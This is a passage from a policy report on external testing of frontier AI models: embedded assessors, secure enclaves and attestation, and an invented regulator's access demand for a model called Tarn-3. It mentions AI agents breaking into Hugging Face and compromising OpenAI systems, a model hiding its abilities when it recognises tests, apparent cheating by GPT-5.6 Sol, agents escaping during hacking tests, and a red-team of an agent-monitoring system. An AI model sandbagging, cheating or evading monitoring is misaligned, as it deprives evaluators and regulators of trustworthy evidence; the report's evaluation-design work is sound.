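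The main argument for resident assessors is that some dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, because an agency that receives only the finished model can't observe what earlier versions did inside the company.

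GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and others, argues that embedding assessors allows deeper access under stronger security. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Pilots of six weeks or four months are a first step towards that standard. They might catch a problem in one training run, but they won't show whether the company handles the next problem properly.

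### Running a test inside an enclave

None of these arrangements hides the agency's questions from a dishonest developer, but a secure enclave is meant to. Its processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that software outside the enclave can't read, so someone who owns the computer and inspects its memory should see only scrambled data.

The chip also derives a signing key from secrets stored in it at the factory. It can use this key to sign a statement of which software is running, a process called attestation. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a fingerprint like the one a developer can compute for its weights file. The manufacturer publishes certificates for genuine chips, so anyone can check whether a signature came from one.

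Engineers designed enclaves for customers who don't trust the company that rents them computers. Trask and colleagues adapt them for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other. A test goes roughly like this:

1. **Agree on the code.** Each side reviews the program that will load the model, ask the questions and release the results. Testers can write their part using a mock model, a harmless stand-in that accepts the same commands. If one side wants to hide some lines, a tool checks that they use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, and can't send data out.
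2. **Start the enclave.** One side launches the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch it off but gets no extra view inside.
3. **Check the attestation.** The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. Both sides compare these hashes with the ones they expect. Each also supplies a random number that the signed statement must include, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
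4. **Load the secrets.** The signed statement contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to send encrypted weights and the agency uses it to send encrypted questions, and only that enclave can decrypt them.
5. **Run the test.** The program starts only after both sides approve it.
6. **Release the agreed outputs.** For example, both sides might get the overall score, and the agency alone might get the model's answers.
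7. **Shut down.** The enclave deletes its files and the chip destroys the memory key, which leaves any remaining data unreadable.

Tlaie and Farrell sort the technical protections for remote testing into five kinds, and an enclave provides some better than others. It provides input privacy because neither side sees the other's files, and output verification because a signed result shows which program produced it. The approval steps help with what Tlaie and Farrell call flow governance, which is control over who may use what for which purpose.

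An enclave protects output privacy less well, because the answers may reveal something about the model or the questions. It also verifies inputs only partially, since a hash shows which file the developer loaded but not whether it was the right one to test. Tlaie and Farrell therefore want technical protections combined with physical and legal ones, such as confidentiality agreements, with the choice depending on how capable the likely attackers are and whether they intend harm.

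### Is the tested model the one customers use?

The enclave can hash the weights as they arrive and include the hash in the signed result. To confirm that the developer didn't load a safer model than the one it sells, the agency also needs a matching hash from the machines that serve customers.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing a model inside a secure enclave. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. The developer also serves customers from enclaves, which hash the weights again and stop if the hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

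Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. This changes the hash, so the match fails even if the model behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues round the weights inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the smaller file came from the larger one. The statement proves only where the smaller file came from, not that the two models behave the same. In their experiments, a rounded model in an enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the unrounded one on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) scored 58.9%, although other settings differed too.

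A developer can also change a product's behaviour without changing the weights. A new system prompt, a weaker filter or access to the internet could make the same model much more dangerous, and the fingerprint would still match. An agency can also hash the system prompt, filters and settings, but it would then have to deal with a mismatch whenever the developer made a routine change to them.

A matching fingerprint also can't prove that every customer gets the audited model, because it covers only the machines that produce attestations. A developer could run another version elsewhere for its own staff or a favoured client. Nor can the fingerprint show that the developer kept the test questions out of training, or that the test was well designed.

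### What the pilots have achieved

| Project | Model | Test | Time or cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic (2024) | GPT-2, standing in for an Anthropic model | Five rows of a biology dataset | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for transfer and computing | No real secrets; the model's design was visible |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits per weight | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | About 48 times the GPU price per token | No GPU; small, rounded model |
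| Google DeepMind and partners (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased safety prompts | "Less than 5%" extra computing, a figure from NVIDIA | One GPU; some code hidden; Google helped verify its own system |

The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation at all. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, connected the UK institute and Anthropic through an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection. The process took 28 minutes, and the two sides spent nearly all of that time preparing and approving the test, even though everyone was on the same call.

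Schnabl and colleagues' costs were high mainly because they used Amazon enclaves that had no GPU. Running the model on ordinary processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again, mostly because it needed a larger machine. With the same number of processor cores, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside, a slowdown of about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

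NVIDIA's figure for the slowdown, under 5%, is much lower, but it dates from 2023, and Trask and colleagues cite it without reporting a measurement of their own. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI using processor and GPU enclaves, cites several studies of the slowdown. An agency should ask for a measurement on the model and test it plans to run.

The Google pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini with prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither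 evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or answers.

The double-blind evaluation was an advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the term suggests. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything, because Gemini relied on some proprietary code that the team judged too difficult to replace. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash independently. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. An agency investigating Google would have reason to ask for another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

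Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-weight model, at 2 terabytes, would need at least 25 of those GPUs just to hold the file. The enclaves would have to encrypt the traffic between them, and the 2024 team warned that its timing could still leak information about the model. Google and its partners plan to try clusters next. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, so US government testers may gain experience with the same software.

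### When the developer owns the hardware

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on enclaves, in which someone with access to the machine interferes with its hardware. Schnabl and colleagues also list memory aliasing, a flaw that makes two addresses refer to the same memory, as a reason to stop trusting vulnerable versions. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses, but an agency shouldn't assume that an enclave will withstand a determined owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

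Trask and colleagues argue that the owner of the computers and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, and the whole design depends on this assumption. If a physical attack works, the owner may be able to break the protection alone.

When the developer owns the machine, the attack threatens the agency, because the developer already has the weights but could read the agency's test questions. If the developer extracted the chip's signing key, it could also forge an attestation for a test that never ran, or for a different model. When the agency owns the machine, the developer could lose its weights, much as it could if it gave the agency a copy.

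Putting the enclave in a neutral company's data centre reduces both dangers, provided both sides trust that company's guards. The agency could also buy the machine, seal the case and install it at the developer's site under a camera that both sides can check. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to forge but weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or questions.

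If one side has to bear the physical risk, it should usually be the agency, because it can write new questions after a leak, but a developer can't recall its weights. The exception is a test containing secrets that the government can't risk leaking. For example, it would be unwise to load the classified hacking benchmarks planned under the June 2026 executive order into an enclave at a developer's data centre.

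### Which tests fit which arrangement

| Test | Extended interface | Supervised room | Resident assessors | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of secret questions | Works, but may expose the questions | Works, but may expose the questions | Makes little use of their access | Best fit |
| Attacks on a product's filters | Best fit | Works | Works | Needs the filters inside too |
| Fine-tuning on a dangerous task | Works if the developer offers training | Works | Works | Possible in principle, but no pilot tried it |
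| Exploring activations | Depends on the functions offered | Good for short projects | Good for long projects | Poor fit |
| Agents attacking a simulated network | Works | Works | Works | Difficult, because enclaves restrict outside connections |
| Training runs, records and monitoring | Poor fit | Documents only | Best fit | Poor fit |

Fixed questions suit an enclave because both sides can approve the program once and little data needs to leave. A thousand pass-or-fail results take up 125 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model. Activations take up far more space. A model with a trillion weights might have 100 layers, each with 10,000 activations of two bytes. Recording them all produces 2 megabytes per token, so a million tokens produce 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. If testers take that much data out, the developer can no longer rule out theft by limiting how much leaves.

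Testers could leave the activations inside the enclave and take out only summaries, such as the scores from a probe. But in exploratory work, testers use each result to decide what to try next, and each new experiment may need new code. If every approval took the roughly 27 minutes that people spent on the 2024 pilot, 40 small experiments would need about 18 hours of meetings. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

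The agency and the developer could avoid most of the meetings by approving a toolkit in advance, with functions for reading a layer, training a probe and suppressing a direction, and letting testers combine them freely. But as the toolkit grows, it gets harder to be sure that no combination of individually harmless functions can reconstruct the weights. For now, an agency that wants to explore a model's internals would do better to work in a room at the developer's offices, and could reserve the enclave for its most secret questions.

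Hacking tests are also awkward to run in an enclave, because the agent needs tools and a network to attack, and someone has to fit these inside the enclave or open a connection to the outside. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain such an agent, because any change it made to its own software would break the attestation and halt the machine. That seems optimistic, because the chip measures the software as it loads, and those measurements wouldn't necessarily reflect a change the agent made later.

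According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests in an enclave are easier to repeat because anyone with the approved code can run it again. The results from assessors working on the developer's premises depend much more on who the assessors are and whom they happened to talk to.

### Can the Commission switch off logs on a developer's machines?

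The European Commission can have logging disabled even when the provider hosts the test, but this is hard to enforce on an ordinary server. The questions pass through the provider's memory in readable form, so a dishonest provider could turn off its usual logs and keep a copy somewhere else. The Commission would probably find out only if a later model did suspiciously well on the same questions.

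An enclave is better for keeping test questions secret. Both sides approve software that keeps no record of questions or answers, and the enclave's attestation shows that the approved software is running. Outside the enclave, the provider can still keep the connection and traffic records it needs to notice a theft. The Commission's decision could require an enclave for secret questions and list the records the provider may keep.

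The wording of the power could cause trouble in a supervised room, because "any logging measures that could track or record" the Commission's access seems broad enough to include door records and security cameras. But the Commission can use the power only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The provider should be able to keep a camera on the door running, since it doesn't reveal the questions, but might have to turn off a camera that can read the testers' screens.

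Tests of agents are the hardest case, because somebody has to watch for the agent escaping. Disabling all monitoring during a hacking test would be reckless after the incidents of 2026. The Commission's testers could keep the full record themselves, while the provider blocks unapproved connections and has the right to stop the test in an emergency. The system could also write an encrypted log that can be opened only with keys from both sides or by court order, in case one side later accuses the other of stealing weights or copying questions.

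## Drafting an access demand and checking that it was met

The following case is invented. An AI company called Tarnbrook is about to release a model, Tarn-3. A national regulator, the Authority, wants to know whether Tarn-3 would give dangerous help with cyberattacks if its safeguards failed. The Authority's statute resembles the EU's access rules, except that it clearly covers unreleased models.

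An official writes a first draft: "Tarnbrook shall deliver all weights and code for Tarn-3 within ten working days so that the Authority can assess its safety."

This demand covers too much, and it could still leave the Authority without what it needs. Tarnbrook could comply by handing over a drive of weights and millions of lines of code, and the Authority might then spend months getting the model to run. Nobody could say which materials were necessary, because "assess its safety" doesn't identify a test.

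### Narrowing the draft

| Clause | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Assess its safety" | With refusals and cyber filters removed, can Tarn-3 complete attacks that the best public model can't? |
| Version | "Tarn-3" | The release candidate of 2 March and Tarnbrook's existing helpful-only version, each identified by a fingerprint of its weights file |
| Access level | All weights and code | Queries with cyber filters off, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to the model's tools and settings |
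| Place | The Authority's computers | The model on Tarnbrook's servers and the simulated networks on the Authority's, with no route to the internet |
| Performance | Nothing | 1,200 tokens a second written by the model; at most two seconds' wait before each reply |
| Time | Ten days to deliver | Five working days to set up, then 20 working days of ten hours |
| Logging | Nothing | Tarnbrook records connections and traffic volumes, but no prompts or outputs; the Authority keeps a full record |
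| Staff | Nothing | Six named testers; one Tarnbrook engineer who answers within two hours |
| Outputs | Nothing | The Authority takes transcripts and scores, and keeps working exploits encrypted |
| Deletion | Nothing | Accounts close on the last day; the Authority deletes the exploits after a year, or after any court case ends |
| Moving up a level | Starts at the top | Only after results listed in the demand |
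| Disputes | Nothing | A technical referee answers within two working days, and lost days don't count |

The question assumes that the safeguards have failed, so this test leaves them out.

The question also needs a baseline, because an attack that anyone could already carry out with a public model doesn't show much about what Tarn-3 adds. Similarly, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk to cover help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". The Authority therefore picks 300 tasks that the best public model failed under the same conditions. It counts a task as solved if Tarn-3 succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Before testing, it decides that 30 solved tasks would be dangerous, so that neither side can move the number afterwards. Thirty is a policy judgement, and another regulator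 might choose 10.

The Authority drops the weights from its demand because it has no query results yet, so it couldn't show that queries are inadequate. It drops the source code because the testers only need to know how to connect the model to its tools.

Testing on Tarnbrook's servers makes the Authority dependent on Tarnbrook. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Those projects had no legal power behind them, but the Authority faces the same risk. Adan and colleagues treat a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. The Authority can come close to that standard by letting Tarnbrook interrupt a test only in an emergency, such as an agent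 escaping, and requiring it to restore access the same day.

The staff clause has to list the experience each tester needs, because there are few existing requirements to copy. The AI Office was still asking experts what to require of outside evaluators in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework California passed in September for designating qualified private evaluators, but the framework doesn't oblige any developer to use one.

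### How much capacity does the test need?

The Authority plans 10 attempts at each of 300 tasks, with up to 200,000 tokens an attempt, for a total of at most 600 million tokens (300 × 10 × 200,000). Twenty working days of 10 hours contain 720,000 seconds, so the model has to generate an average of about 833 tokens a second to reach that total. If each session generates 50 tokens a second, the testers need about 17 sessions running at once, which is a small load for a company with millions of customers.

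Now suppose Tarnbrook sets a lower limit, and Tarn-3 can complete 60 of the 300 tasks, each one time in ten, and can't do the other 240 at all.

| Tokens a second | Attempts per task | Chance of solving a task the model completes one time in ten | Tasks solved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 833 | 10 | 65% | 39 |
| 500 | 6 | 47% | 28 |
| 250 | 3 | 27% | 16 |
| 83 | 1 | 10% | 6 |

Tarn-3 would almost certainly exceed the threshold of 30 at the full rate and almost certainly stay below it at 250 tokens a second, even though only the rate limit differs.

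The testers could keep ten attempts and cut each one to 60,000 tokens, or keep the token allowance and drop 210 of the tasks. Either cut would weaken the test. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of METR, cites a June 2026 evaluation in which AISI found that scores in software, maths, medicine and hacking varied with the number of tokens and attempts.

A rate of 833 tokens a second also leaves no slack. If faults cost the testers five of their 20 days, they need 1,111 tokens a second for the rest, so the demand specifies 1,200. Running the test day and night for all 20 days would lower the required rate to 347, but somebody would have to watch the agents overnight. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. To finish in five working days, the Authority's test would need 3,333 tokens a second.

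The performance clause has to specify the rate in tokens *written*. An agent normally rereads its transcript before each step, so if it takes 200 steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each, it writes 200,000 tokens but reads nearly 20 million. A limit that counted both would cut the number of attempts to about a hundredth, and Tarnbrook could still claim to have provided the rate in the demand.

Waiting time matters for the same reason. At 50 tokens a second, the model spends 67 minutes writing in each attempt. A 30-second wait before each of the 200 steps would add 100 minutes, so the testers would need about 42 sessions instead of 17.

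### When the testers may ask for more

The demand lists the results that would justify a higher level:

- Refusals could change the answer. The testers count every task with a refusal and no success as if Tarn-3 had solved it. If that brings the total to 30, Tarnbrook must let them fine-tune the refusals away. With 22 tasks solved and 14 more spoiled by refusals, for example, the true figure could be as high as 36.
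- Tarn-3 seems to be holding back. Its written reasoning might mention failing on purpose, or it might do worse than its predecessor at hacking while beating it at ordinary programming. The testers may then fine-tune it on correct demonstrations, alongside a control model.
- Fine-tuning leaves a specific doubt that a named experiment on the activations could settle. The testers may run that experiment on Tarnbrook's machines.

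Tarnbrook has five working days to open the next level of access, and the testers get ten more days to use it. Without those extra days, a trigger in the last week would leave them no time to use the new access. If Tarn-3 solves 30 tasks on queries alone, that answers the question, and the testers can't get more access under this demand. No result leads to a transfer of the weights, which would require a new decision with its own reasons.

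Before testing starts, the two sides choose a referee for factual disputes, such as whether a limit is really slowing the tests. Undisputed access continues while a dispute is being settled. An EU institution would probably have to make the final decision itself and treat the referee's view as advice, since it can't freely hand its powers to an outsider. Legal disputes go to court. Each move to a higher level of access is a separate decision, so Tarnbrook can challenge one without halting the query tests.

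GovAI recommends that developers give evaluators any extra information they ask for unless there is a specific reason not to, and that they share that reason. Granting requests by default suits assessors working inside a company, but would be too generous for a demand limited to a narrow question. Explaining a refusal in writing takes Tarnbrook very little effort and lets the referee judge the reasons.

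### If Tarnbrook plans to publish the weights

If Tarn-3 were going to be published, the tests would instead have to measure what an attacker with a stated budget, say $1 million, could turn it into. The demand would start with fine-tuning, ask for as much computing power as that budget could buy, and require the tests to finish before publication.

Existing texts support this. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, recommends fine-tuning access wherever users can fine-tune the model. The FRONTIER Act listed releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

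Tarnbrook's objection to handing over a copy is weaker here, but it still applies. If the tests go badly, Tarnbrook may decide not to publish after all, and a leak from the Authority would take away that choice. The Authority can get its answer without that risk if the fine-tuning is done on Tarnbrook's machines.

### If the model may be hiding its abilities

Suppose instead that the weights will stay private, but a whistleblower reports that Tarn-3 does worse on hacking tasks whenever it recognises a test. Another 3,000 queries would tell the Authority little more. It can start by fine-tuning Tarn-3 on correct demonstrations of perhaps 20 suspect tasks and comparing the results with those from a control model.

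That would show what Tarn-3 can do, though not necessarily whether recognising tests had lowered its scores. If the Authority needs to know that too, it should ask to suppress the recognition in the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This requires white-box access for one experiment in a room at Tarnbrook's offices. The logging clause then matters more, because it must also keep secret which signs the testers are looking for.

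### Signs that access was inadequate

In the original case, the testers begin with an acceptance test, running harmless tasks at the full planned load. The 20 days start only when the system passes. The testers then run a shorter version every morning to help them notice later changes.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained refusals | Set a harmless task that needs the same skill; ask Tarnbrook which filters were on | The helpful-only version kept a few refusals |
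| Throttling | Record the speed and waiting time of every request and compare them with the clause | A fault on the Authority's own network |
| A changed model | Check the fingerprint at the start and end; ask the same fixed questions every morning | Random variation in the answers |
| Late delivery | Date each item on arrival; count only days when everything worked | The Authority asked late or vaguely |
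| Missing reasoning | Compare the number of reasoning tokens the system reports with the length of the text it shows | The model solved the task without writing much |

The fixed questions catch only large changes. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, a gap of up to about 9 points between two mornings could be chance. Token probabilities for a fixed passage can reveal much smaller changes, because they should barely move from one day to the next if the model is the same. A few hundred each morning would be far too few to reconstruct any part of the model, so Tarnbrook has little reason to refuse to provide them.

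A developer should keep the same records. If the Authority later blames a poor test on throttling, Tarnbrook's traffic logs may show that the testers never used more than half the capacity they had.

Real evaluators have worked with worse access than this. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to GovAI, they couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

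Limited access can still be useful if it reveals a problem. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and, GovAI reports, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Finding nothing in those three weeks would have been only weak evidence that the system was secure.

### Reporting a weak test

Suppose Tarnbrook had held the rate at 250 tokens a second, and Tarn-3 had solved 16 tasks. "Tarn-3 stayed below the Authority's danger threshold" would be true, and most readers would take it as a finding of safety. The Authority's report should begin more like this:

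> The Authority tested the Tarn-3 release candidate of 2 March and its helpful-only version for 20 working days, using only queries, with cyber filters off. Tarnbrook's rate limit allowed three attempts per task instead of the planned ten. Tarn-3 solved 16 of 300 tasks, against a threshold of 30. A model that completes a task one time in ten fails all three attempts about 73% of the time, so this result does not show that Tarn-3 is below the threshold. The Authority did not test the safeguards. The result does not cover later versions.

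The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the obvious standard to cite in an access demand. The Forum's founding members include METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions as at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to internals; enough computing power and time for thorough and exploratory testing; and freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and present their results. The Authority's planned test would meet that minimum, though the throttled one arguably wouldn't.

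SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has turned AEF-1 into working rules. It discloses which configurations it tested and for how long. If its access was insufficient, it also states how this likely affected its judgement of the risk. That statement is the most useful part, because few readers could work out how a result changes when testers get three attempts instead of ten.

A regulator should write these duties into the demand. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting, and proposes a standard format that includes the level and type of access. STREAM, a more detailed standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks, so the Authority would have to adapt it for hacking.

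The report also has to state what the test didn't cover. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version, uses and conditions on record, listing whatever the evaluators left out, and requiring a fresh review when the developer updates the model. Redwood Research's summary of the OpenAI investigation similarly explains that nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI had put those other events out of scope.

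Scoring rules need the same openness, since better access wouldn't have solved METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation, the estimate was 11.3 hours if the model's apparent cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The Authority should decide before testing how to score attempts that break the rules, and publish the results under both methods if the choice matters.

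Tarnbrook will want to redact some of this. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential information but not remove unfavourable results, and it tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The investigators at OpenAI gave a similar assurance that, except where their post noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" (as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

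ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation. Here that covers the working exploits and the secret tasks, but not the rate limit, the number of attempts or the count of refusals. Those are no use to an attacker, and without them nobody can judge how significant the 16 solved tasks are.
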